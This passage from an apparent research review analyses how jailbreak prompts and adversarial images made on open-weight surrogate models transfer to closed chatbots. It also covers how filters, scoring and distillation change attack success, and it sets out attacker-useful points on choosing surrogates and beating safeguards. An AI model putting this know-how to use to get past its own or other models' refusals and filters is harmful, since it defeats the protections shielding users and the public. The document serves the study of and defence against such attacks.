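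Suffixes in the 2023 style do poorly in these studies. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search on Vicuna and reached 82 percent on GPT-3.5, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven methods by sending prompts made on the open-weight Qwen3-8B to OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The original suffix method succeeded 2.0 percent of the time on o4-mini and 2.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, reached 18.7 and 27.3 percent. The study's own reinforcement learning method reached 64.0 and 71.3 percent.

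The targets alone can't explain such a large gap between the suffixes and the best method. A nonsense suffix may depend on quirks of one network, whereas a misleading framing can work on any model that understands it. If so, the open-weight model is useful mainly for testing attacks beforehand, and access to its gradient matters less. The highest success rates call for some caution, though, because the researchers reused prompts that had already succeeded on Qwen3-8B. If they excluded the failures, an attacker starting from a new request would succeed less often.

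Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, combined the two approaches by training a language model to write jailbreak prompts and then refining the prompts by gradient search on Qwen2.5-14B. They sent the resulting text to other models unchanged. When the target was open, they also ran the search directly on it, as an attacker with a perfect copy could do. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two versions of the search. They did not report the starting prompts' success rates on the closed models.

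| Target | Starting prompts | Refined on Qwen2.5-14B | Refined on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 20.8 | not possible |
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 29.5 | not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 36.2 | not possible |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 9B | 15.7 | 43.9 | 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1 | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| Yi 6B | 33.8 | 56.3 | 57.8 |

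On the four open targets, refining prompts on an unrelated surrogate added about 20 to 28 points. Refining them on the target itself added at most another 13 and, for Mistral, nothing. This is one attack on small models, but it is the kind of comparison needed to test the third premise, that a copy is little better than a public model. The closed-model results lack a baseline for the starting prompts, which were already jailbreak attempts, so some of the 20.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not be due to the surrogate's gradient.

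Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared five surrogate-based methods with a baseline of plain requests, and the older gradient methods look weak in that comparison. They replayed prompts from the five methods, with up to 15 tries for each of 100 requests. On GPT-4o, the methods succeeded on 8 to 16 percent of requests, while the plain requests, also with 15 tries, succeeded on 7 percent. With only 100 requests, most of that difference could be chance. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the methods succeeded on 2 to 5 percent, no better than the 5 percent for plain requests. The fifth succeeded on 44 percent, but Yang and colleagues class it as a manually designed attack, so its success is poor evidence for the value of gradients. Luo and Han left the most advanced closed models out of the main experiment because the success rate in pilot runs was so close to zero.

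Results from a related attack, indirect prompt injection, suggest why a weak surrogate may be a poor guide. In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked many models. The organisers then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model.

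An attacker can't use a weakly defended surrogate to choose which attacks to send to the closed model, because weak attacks succeed on it as well as strong ones. A well-defended surrogate filters out more of the weak attacks. The best public surrogate may therefore be the one that is hardest to jailbreak rather than the one with the highest benchmark scores, although similarity in how the surrogate and the target represent their inputs may also matter.

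The premise that attacks made on open-weight models succeed against the target often enough to be worth trying is thus roughly right for the better methods and the closed models of 2025. It fails for the older suffixes, and the near-zero success rates in the pilot runs are a reason not to extend it to the most advanced models. In the earlier worked example, where attempts are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of detection, raising the success rate per attempt from 2 percent to 21 percent, close to the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would raise the attacker's overall chance of success from 29 percent to about 84 percent.

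### The model and the service around it

An outsider who tests a closed service sees only the combined result of the model and the filters around it. Suppose the model complies with a jailbreak with probability $m$, and the filters miss the exchange with probability $g$ when it does. Then

$$\text{success against the service} = m \times g$$

A measured success rate of 21 percent could come from a model that complies 21 percent of the time and has no effective filter, or from one that complies 84 percent of the time behind filters that block three quarters of those exchanges. In the second case, the surrogate is a good guide to how the model responds but not to what gets through the service's filters.

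None of the transfer rates on closed models separates $m$ from $g$. Wu and colleagues list filtering, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons why closed models were harder to attack, and say their experiments can't distinguish between them. Meade and colleagues put their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an appendix partly because they didn't know what filters the provider was using, or whether it had already patched the models against known suffixes. Luo and Han point out that a provider can apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, so a prompt that fails from a researcher's account might work from a new one.

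Luo and Han tested filters by adding them to two small closed models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used five attacks, two of them from the surrogate-based group. A pair of public classifiers that screened only inputs cut the attacks' success by an average of 90.4 percent on the first model and 84.8 percent on the second. The pair also blocked 1.2 percent of harmless prompts chosen to look risky. A larger combination, which also rewrote inputs and screened outputs, cut success by 100.0 and 96.3 percent but blocked about 8 percent of the harmless prompts.

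These reductions apply to attackers who didn't plan for the filters, since Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models. The filters were public, so a better-prepared attacker could have downloaded them to practise on, which wouldn't be possible with a commercial provider's private classifiers. Yang and colleagues concede that a simple filter for improbable text can still detect even their improved prompts.

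### What counts as a success

The scoring method can change a transfer rate as much as the attack does. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count every other reply as a success. Yang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 replied to an ordinary suffix attack mostly that the text was jumbled. Such a judge could easily record that reply as a jailbreak.

Meade and colleagues replaced phrase matching with Llama Guard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content. Its ratings of 256 replies agreed fairly well with human ratings (kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They attribute their disagreement with Zou and colleagues to the wider range of models they tested, not to the change from phrase matching. However, Llama Guard can flag a toxic reply that doesn't help with the request, and the team cut replies off after 64 tokens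 (short pieces of text), often too early to show whether any instructions would have been usable.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate depends on the threshold. Its judge rates replies from 0 to 5, where 4 means a nearly complete set of instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. Across four open-weight target models, an established method, Crescendo, reached at least 4 on 56 to 78 percent of requests but reached 5 on only 8 to 24 percent. Wu and colleagues count a reply as harmful if their judge gives it at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which does not establish whether the reply would help anyone.

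The number of tries is just as important. With $D$ requests and $N$ tries at each, let $I_{d,n}$ be 1 if try $n$ at request $d$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Researchers may report either of these as the attack success rate:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{DN}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} I_{d,n} \qquad \text{any success} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{n} I_{d,n}$$

If an attacker tries each of ten requests five times and succeeds once on each, the average success rate is 20 percent, but the any-success rate is 100 percent. The average is the right measure for a single attempt, and the any-success rate is the right one for an attacker who can keep trying without being stopped.

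As a baseline, Luo and Han repeatedly sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 complied at least once on 46 percent of the requests in 5 tries, 56 percent in 15, 63 percent in 36 and 67 percent in 80, so a jailbreak that reached 67 percent on GPT-3.5 in 80 tries would have added nothing. GPT-4o's baseline rose only from 7 to 11 percent over the same range, so correcting for the baseline matters much more for some targets than for others.

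A single try can instead understate how well an attack transfers, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. When the competition's organisers sent successful attacks back to the same model, the attacks worked again at least 50 percent of the time for the Claude and GPT families, but not every time. If an attack works only half the time on the model it originally beat, a transfer rate of 44 percent is more impressive than it sounds.

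Results also vary between runs of the same search. The original report on the BEAST attack gave a success rate of 95.0 percent on Vicuna for the requests used in the search. When Meade and colleagues repeated the search three times, the success rate averaged 33.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 25.2 points.

How well these prompts transfer to either model varies with the requests, so even a careful average applies only to the requests it covers. Yang and colleagues tested their Llama 3 prompts on the original requests and two other collections. With GPT-4, the prompts worked on 13.5 percent of the original requests and on 59.4 and 15.4 percent of the other two collections. With GPT-3.5, the rates were 72.2 percent on the original requests and 85.2 and 10.9 percent on the others.

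### Screening prompts with small models

Defenders can also use transfer. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large open-weight models and replayed them on six small ones with 125 million to about a billion parameters. Many of the prompts drew unsafe replies from the small models at least some of the time, while harmless prompts almost never did.

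That difference is enough for a warning system, even if most replies to a given jailbreak are safe. In Cai and colleagues' safeguard, a small draft model writes 20 quick replies to each incoming prompt, and Llama Guard reads the prompt together with the drafts. If Llama Guard flags more than 15 percent of the drafts as unsafe, the prompt never reaches the large model.

The best version reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4 percent compared with running Llama Guard on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57 percent for nonsense suffixes but only 7.7 percent for the readable prompts of a method called AutoDAN. Compared with running Llama Guard on the large model's finished reply, the draft system missed 17.4 percent fewer attacks on average, but the results varied so much between settings that it can't have been better in all of them. Its clearest advantage was speed. It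 caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's reply took more than 334 seconds in the slowest case. All three arrangements handled about 98 percent of harmless prompts correctly.

Cai and colleagues measured transfer from large models to small ones, so these results don't show that an attacker can prepare jailbreaks on a tiny model and use them on a large one. A small model with weak refusals might also answer a harmful request even if the jailbreak had no effect, which is useful for a detector but gives an attacker little information about the target.

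The draft models are open-weight, so an attacker could search for prompts that make the draft model reply safely and the target model reply harmfully. Cai and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. A provider could make it harder by not revealing which draft model it uses, or by training a private one.

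## Adversarial images, and why some attacks carry over and others do not

Most chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can also try an image jailbreak, a picture that gets the model to answer the harmful requests sent with it. In principle this should be easier than a text jailbreak, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. Two teams tried to transfer image jailbreaks between models in 2024 and almost entirely failed. This was unexpected, because researchers had long known that images altered to fool one image classifier can also fool others, and text jailbreaks made on open-weight models had sometimes worked on closed ones.

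### Image jailbreaks that worked on only one model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers often build one from three parts. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts those numbers into the form the language model receives words in, and the language model writes the answer.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. They used gradients to search for a single image that would make harmful replies more likely across a collection of requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored the replies for being both harmful and useful. Every search succeeded on the model it attacked within 500 steps. The images had little or no effect on other models, including those that shared the attacked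 model's image encoder or language model. Images made by attacking eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as a single model had taken, but failed on every model outside the group.

Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. Four of the models started from identical parts and differed only in that three had seen extra training data. An image made on the first raised the scores of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the model it was made on. Further training of a single model weakened the effect. An image made after one pass through the training data scored about 40 percent after three passes, compared with about 30 percent with no attack. Attacking eight nearly identical models together gave almost full success on most of the related models left out of the attack. The exception was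 a model whose developers had first trained the projector on its own, and nothing transferred to it.

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models that converts images into tokens and processes them together with text tokens. The conversion blocks the gradient, so the team replaced it with a smooth approximation. Their best images got harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter version on 72.5 percent of new requests, up from 2.5 percent with no attack. The images never worked on the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, an unrelated model, they reached 10.0 percent, against a baseline of 8.8 percent. The best text suffix made on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon reached 41.3 percent on LLaVA-1.6.

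This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. In a related test, the most successful type of image worked 70.0 percent of the time with the approximation in place but 0.0 percent once the model processed pictures normally, so these images failed even on the unmodified version of the model used to make them. Another type worked 47.5 percent of the time without the approximation and still failed on other models, which is better evidence against transfer. The larger Chameleon was also an unusually hard target, because it refused 98.8 percent of the requests before any attack.

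### Changing the input and changing the representation

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute the failures to where the attack acts. A network turns its input into a representation, a list of internal numbers, and computes its output from that. Models trained for the same task tend to produce similar outputs from similar inputs, but their representations can differ. An attack can therefore transfer if it changes the input, but usually not if it changes the representation.

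A simple case shows why. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of input $x$, with $H$ numbers in it, and let $w$ be the weights that turn it into an output. A second network transforms the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w$$

The two adjustments cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input:

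$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

"Every input" includes altered ones. If an attacker changes $x$ to $x+\delta$, both networks make exactly the same mistake, and the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation instead. The output of the first network changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the output of the second by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

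The two effects are equal only if $w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta$, so the representations must line up in the direction that affects the output. For example, with $H=2$, the first network might use only the first of its two numbers, and the second network might store the same two numbers in the opposite order. Adding 1 to the first number in each network then raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

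Real representations have thousands of dimensions, which makes accidental alignment very unlikely. Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the most damaging $\delta$ of a given size for the first network, which points along $w$. The share of the effect that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

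where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. At $H = 4096$, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average is about 1.2 percent of the original effect, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. By a bound that Gupta and colleagues give, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is less than three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues concede that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Their derivation also does not directly explain the puzzle, because an image is an input too. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly. They answer that only text is really an input to the language model inside. An image reaches it as numbers from a projector that each model learned separately, so altering the image is more like altering the representation. This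 claim about projectors needs separate evidence.

### Testing the explanation

The first tests used ten image classifiers with the same design and different random starting points. Changes to the pixels fooled other classifiers about as often as the ones they were made on, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal representations fooled the source classifiers just as well but mostly failed on the others. Changes at the first layer carried over somewhat better, possibly because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much there.

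For language models, the researchers compared text suffixes with soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers that enter the model where word representations would normally go. They trained soft prompts on each of eight models and tried them on others with representations of the same size. Most had no effect on the new model. But the soft prompts were erratic even on their source models, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

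The most direct test used 16 vision-language models from Prismatic, the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. This time the attack was a text suffix, made on two models at a time and tried on the other 14 without an image. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Success tended to be higher when the source and target shared a language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference. Text attacks could therefore transfer within a suite where image attacks had failed, so these models were not resistant to transferred attacks in general.

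If transfer depends on alignment, representation attacks should transfer between models whose representations are aligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 related models in total. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models. They also measured representation similarity, which is how close two models' internal activations are for the same inputs. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. A second measure, CKA, was above 0.99 for related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones. CKA doesn't change when one representation is rotated relative to another, so by the derivation above, a high CKA doesn't guarantee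 that an attack will transfer.

No two of the vision-language models had similar representations of pictures just after the projector, but by the last layer, those with the same language model had become similar again. When the researchers optimised the projector's output directly instead of the pixels, the attack did transfer. This suggests that the projector is the main obstacle, but an outsider cannot bypass it this way because a closed service accepts only pictures, not projector outputs. The experiments did not include models like Chameleon, which have no projector of this kind.

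### Giving the image less room to overfit

Schaeffer and colleagues had offered a different explanation. A text suffix of 20 tokens has roughly $10^{100}$ possible values, while the images they optimised had about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many possible images, a search can easily find one that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight at once, but nothing that other models share. They suggested that restricting the search might help.

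Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, did this with a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B. They randomly moved, turned and resized the image during the search, penalised pixel-level noise, and rewarded replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. They also reworded each request so that it asked for steps and specified how the reply should begin. The table shows success rates in percent on two sets of requests.

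| Version | Surrogate, SafeBench | Four other open models, SafeBench | Surrogate, AdvBench | Four other open models, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request, no image | 15.9 | 40.8 | 10.2 | 25.5 |
| Image without the restrictions | 89.8 | 52.0 | 63.3 | 29.9 |
| Full method | 81.6 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 57.6 |

On SafeBench, the unrestricted image did better than the restricted one on the surrogate but much worse on the other models, as one would expect from overfitting. The restrictions also led the search to produce shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because developers train most vision-language models to read text in images.

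The results show that image jailbreaks can transfer between independently built models, and they suggest that part of the 2024 failure came from the search method. They don't refute Gupta and colleagues, who never claimed that alignment was the only route to transfer.

The attack succeeded less often on closed models. On GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the image raised average success from 20.0 to 32.3 percent. The researchers had removed the most harmful requests from this test set. All three models are small, and some of the 12-point gain may come from the rewording. Two older image methods scored 11.5 and 14.6 percent, below the 20.0 percent with no attack. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) made its images on the open model Qwen-VL and reports average success of 17.0 percent on GPT-4o, 29.6 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini rate varied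 from 11.4 to 58.7 percent between sets of requests.

### Making a closed model misdescribe a picture

Attackers have done much better when they wanted a closed model to see something that wasn't there. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three public versions of CLIP, an image encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. They started with a source picture $x$ and a picture $t$ of something else, and looked for a small change $\delta$ that would make the encoders represent the source like the other picture:

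$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_j \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(t)\big) \quad\text{with every pixel changed by at most } \varepsilon$$

Here $f_j$ is the $j$-th encoder. Each step of the search compared random crops instead of whole pictures, which built recognisable details into the image. Matching whole pictures was another case of overfitting, since it brought the representations closest together on the encoders but transferred worst.

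Li and colleagues scored each attack by having the target model describe both the altered picture and the picture it was supposed to resemble. They counted a success if a judge rated the descriptions' similarity above 0.3. A stricter test required the description of the altered picture to match every keyword that people had assigned to the intended picture. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues improved the search and tested newer models. The table gives success rates in percent for pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The "wider set" adds two public vision models to the CLIP encoders.

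| Target | Method | Similar description | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Li and colleagues | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 95 | 13 |
| o1 | Li and colleagues | 94 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Li and colleagues | 78 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Li and colleagues | 37 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Li and colleagues | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues, wider set | 73 | 29 |
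| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues, wider set | 75 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Li and colleagues | 85 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues, wider set | 99 | 45 |

The 2025 method succeeded less than half as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-4o, while Claude became far easier to fool. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison over time is rough, but newer and more capable models are clearly not always harder to mislead. Reasoning didn't protect models much either. OpenAI's o3 sometimes identified a picture as looking tampered with but still described the planted content.

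The headline rates depend heavily on what counts as a success. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which used the same three CLIP encoders against GPT, Claude and Gemini models, reports that success rates fell towards zero as the required similarity rose. Attacks also work badly when they can change the pixels only slightly. When Li and colleagues cut the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 4, success fell from 95 to 26 percent on GPT-4o and from 29 to 1 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues found that all such attacks were weak at a limit of 4 on the newest GPT models.

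Success also depends on which public models the attacker uses. Using a few different ones helps, but adding more soon brings little gain. In *Pushing the Frontier*, an older method that used one CLIP encoder at a time succeeded on GPT-6 Astra at most 2 percent of the time. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies altered images that get AI agents to ignore price limits, reports success rates against GPT-4o of 13 percent with one surrogate, 16 percent with another, 41 percent with both, and only 45 percent with four. In a preliminary check on other encoders, its attack worked 82 percent of the time on a CLIP encoder and between 39 and 52 percent on three others.

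### Why seeing is easier to change than refusing

Both kinds of attack change only pixels. Rando and colleagues' image jailbreaks could change the picture without limit, while Li and colleagues' misdescription attacks had to keep it looking like the original. So the size of the permitted change can't explain why misdescription transfers better.

A more likely reason is that every useful vision model learns nearly the same meaning for "dog". Developers train their models on different data, but any model that recognizes dogs well must respond to their ears and muzzles. An attacker who builds those features into a picture is relying on something all the models learned. By contrast, no ordinary picture means "ignore your refusal training". A search for an image with that effect can produce a pattern that works only with one projector and one language model.

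Written words are the exception, because they mean the same thing to different models. This fits the letter-like shapes that Cui and colleagues found, and an older method, FigStep, which puts part of the harmful request into the picture as readable text. In their tests, FigStep had an average success rate of 66.5 percent on five open models, compared with 40.6 percent for plain requests. It requires no gradient search, but it needs a new picture for each request.

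Misuse safeguards are also less likely to stop an attack that makes a model misdescribe an image. A model that calls a panda a dog is wrong, but its answer contains nothing that refusal training or a harmful-content filter would catch. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 making this mistake in their ordinary browser interfaces. These are selected examples and don't give a success rate, but they come from the services people use, with whatever safeguards those services include.

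This account is partly conjecture. Gupta and colleagues list several differences between the image attacks that transfer and those that don't, including whether the image contains meaningful content and whether the same image has to work for every request. They say it is unclear which difference determines whether an attack transfers.

### Robust models as surrogates

If attacks transfer through features that models share, the best surrogate may be one that relies on those features rather than on fragile quirks. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly, may help produce such a surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built a collection of 36 classifier designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They prepared altered images on four small designs and tested them on eight larger ones, using both versions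 of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Standard | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Robust surrogates did better against both kinds of target, and their advantage was larger against robust targets. Comparisons down a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row, because adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on normal images. The pattern also held when the surrogate and the target had quite different designs.

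The result for robust targets agrees with that of Fenaux and colleagues, but the results for standard targets conflict. Fenaux and colleagues did much better with undefended surrogates on CIFAR-10, while Awad and colleagues did somewhat better with robust ones on ImageNet. The two studies also used different attacks and training methods, so an attacker can't yet assume that a robust surrogate is always the better choice.

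### Where a public vision model is good enough

Public encoders are adequate stand-ins for a closed model when an attacker wants it to get the general content of a picture wrong. Attacks built on the wider set of public models succeeded 99 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a perfect copy could add at most 1 percentage point there, and at most 27 on GPT-6 Astra. Since this attack doesn't require extracting the closed model, preventing extraction would do little to stop it.

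The case is weaker for an attacker who needs precise content or a nearly invisible change. When success required every keyword to match, the same attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 29 percent on GPT-6 Astra, so a better surrogate could add at most 55 and 71 percentage points, respectively. No experiment here measured how much of that gain a copy would deliver.

For image jailbreaks, an unrelated public model is usually a poor stand-in, but the near-twin results suggest that a close enough copy could help a great deal. Distillation might bring a surrogate closer to the target, though it may have to be very close, since transfer was lost after a little extra training. An attacker who only wants a harmful answer can instead send a text jailbreak to the same model. The copy would therefore matter mainly to an attacker who has to use an image, for instance because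 the service screens text more strictly than images.

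## What a copy of the target adds

An attacker who extracts a closed model gets an imitation, usually a public model further trained on the target's answers. Wu and colleagues' test on small models suggests that an imitation might add little for text jailbreaks, since using the target itself as the surrogate was at most 13 points better than using an unrelated model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, first studied what makes a jailbreak transfer, then built imitations and tested them.

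### Strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues gave the same 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. Every model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million replies in all, and GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. If $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$ are the scores of one model's replies to one prompt, then

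$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad \text{success} = \max_j s_j$$

A prompt that draws nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Replies varied so much that the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1.

To measure similarity, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They recorded each model's internal representation of each prompt about four fifths of the way through the network, and listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Two models are similar if their lists overlap. Let $G_A$ be the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in model $A$, and $G_B$ the same for model $B$:

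$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Suppose there are only four prompts, asking for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a sonnet and a limerick, and each has one neighbour. In model A, the two recipes are each other's neighbours, and so are the two poems. Model B is the same except that the limerick's neighbour is the bread recipe. The two models have five distinct prompt-neighbour pairs between them and share three, so their similarity is 0.6.

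Similarity scores are harder to interpret for long lists. If two models share a fraction $f$ of their neighbours, their similarity is $f/(2-f)$. At a similarity of 0.28, the models share on average about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, and at 0.42 they share about 59. Two unrelated random arrangements would share about one.

Rotating all of a model's representations leaves these lists unchanged. This property is appropriate for text jailbreaks, which can transfer despite such a rotation, according to Gupta and colleagues' derivation.

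### What similarity predicts

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the scores from the two directions for each pair of models.

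Strength was always a good predictor between highly similar models, but sometimes a poor one between dissimilar models. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six of the 20 are that large, giving 15 pairs, four of them within a single family.

This measure captures how well a surrogate ranks prompts, not how often attacks work. The score could be near 1 even if the target resisted 99 prompts in 100, as long as the surrogate rated the remaining prompt highest. An attacker can use a good ranking to choose which prompts to try first, which is valuable when the provider is watching for failed attempts.

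*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the transfer of suffix attacks across 13 models with the models' similarity, measured by CKA, which Gupta and colleagues also used. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 within model families but −0.34 across them, and three other similarity measures also gave negative values across families. For an attacker choosing among public models unrelated to the target, high similarity was therefore, if anything, a sign of worse transfer. Angell and colleagues used different attacks and different measures of similarity and transfer, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. But Angell and colleagues pooled pairs within and across families, so some of their correlation may simply reflect that related models resemble each other and share weaknesses.

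Wertheizer and colleagues also trained five models to be less similar to another model, by moving their internal activity on harmful prompts away from that model's. The success rate of suffixes made on other models fell from 36 to 1.1 percent on Mistral 7B, and was at most 1.1 percent on the other four. At least part of the drop probably came from making the models harder to jailbreak in general, so it doesn't prove that similarity causes transfer. The training also pushed the models towards refusing, and attacks made directly on the defended models did worse in 21 of 25 tests. If the defence had only made the models unlike public ones, direct attacks would have worked as well as before.

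### Training a student to resemble the target

Distillation changes similarity in the other direction. Angell and colleagues trained three students, each on answers from a teacher in another model family. Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B. The teachers answered 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The researchers added 5,120 of each student's own refusals of harmful requests so that the training would not weaken its safeguards. They sent the teachers no harmful requests for this training, so a filter for such requests would have had nothing to block.

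Similarity between the Gemma teacher and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and in the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity, presumably because the two already shared so much training. An attacker who starts from a close relative of the target may therefore gain little from collecting the target's harmless answers.

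The first test of transfer reused the fixed set of prompts. The researchers selected the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. Distilling the student raised this average in all three pairs, whatever level of strength they required. Since the prompts and the teacher hadn't changed, the student must have become better at identifying prompts that would work on the teacher. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts work on the teacher. If 50 prompts work on the original student, including 15 of the 20, an attacker who sends those 50 succeeds 30 percent of the time. If only 30 work on the distilled student, including the same 15, an attacker who sends those 30 succeeds 50 percent of the time.

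For the second test, the researchers used a gradient search to make new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes made after distillation always transferred better, and those made on the larger students transferred much better.

Greater similarity between student and teacher could explain this second result, but the wording of the answers may also have helped. The search aimed at a harmful answer written by the distilled student with its refusals disabled, and that student had learned to write like its teacher. Yang and colleagues had found that suffixes transfer badly when they force a model into an opening it would not naturally use. A student that knows the teacher's style gives the search a target closer to what the teacher would naturally write, whether or not their internal representations also become more similar.

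Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to distillation-based attacks, and recommend external classifiers. None of their targets had such classifiers, and the largest target had 27 billion parameters. They show the gains in transfer in graphs but give no numbers in the text. They compared each distilled student only with the same model before distillation, not with the best public model or a group of public models.

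### The size of the gain

Three other studies compared tuned and untuned surrogates, mostly against closed models, and reported numbers.

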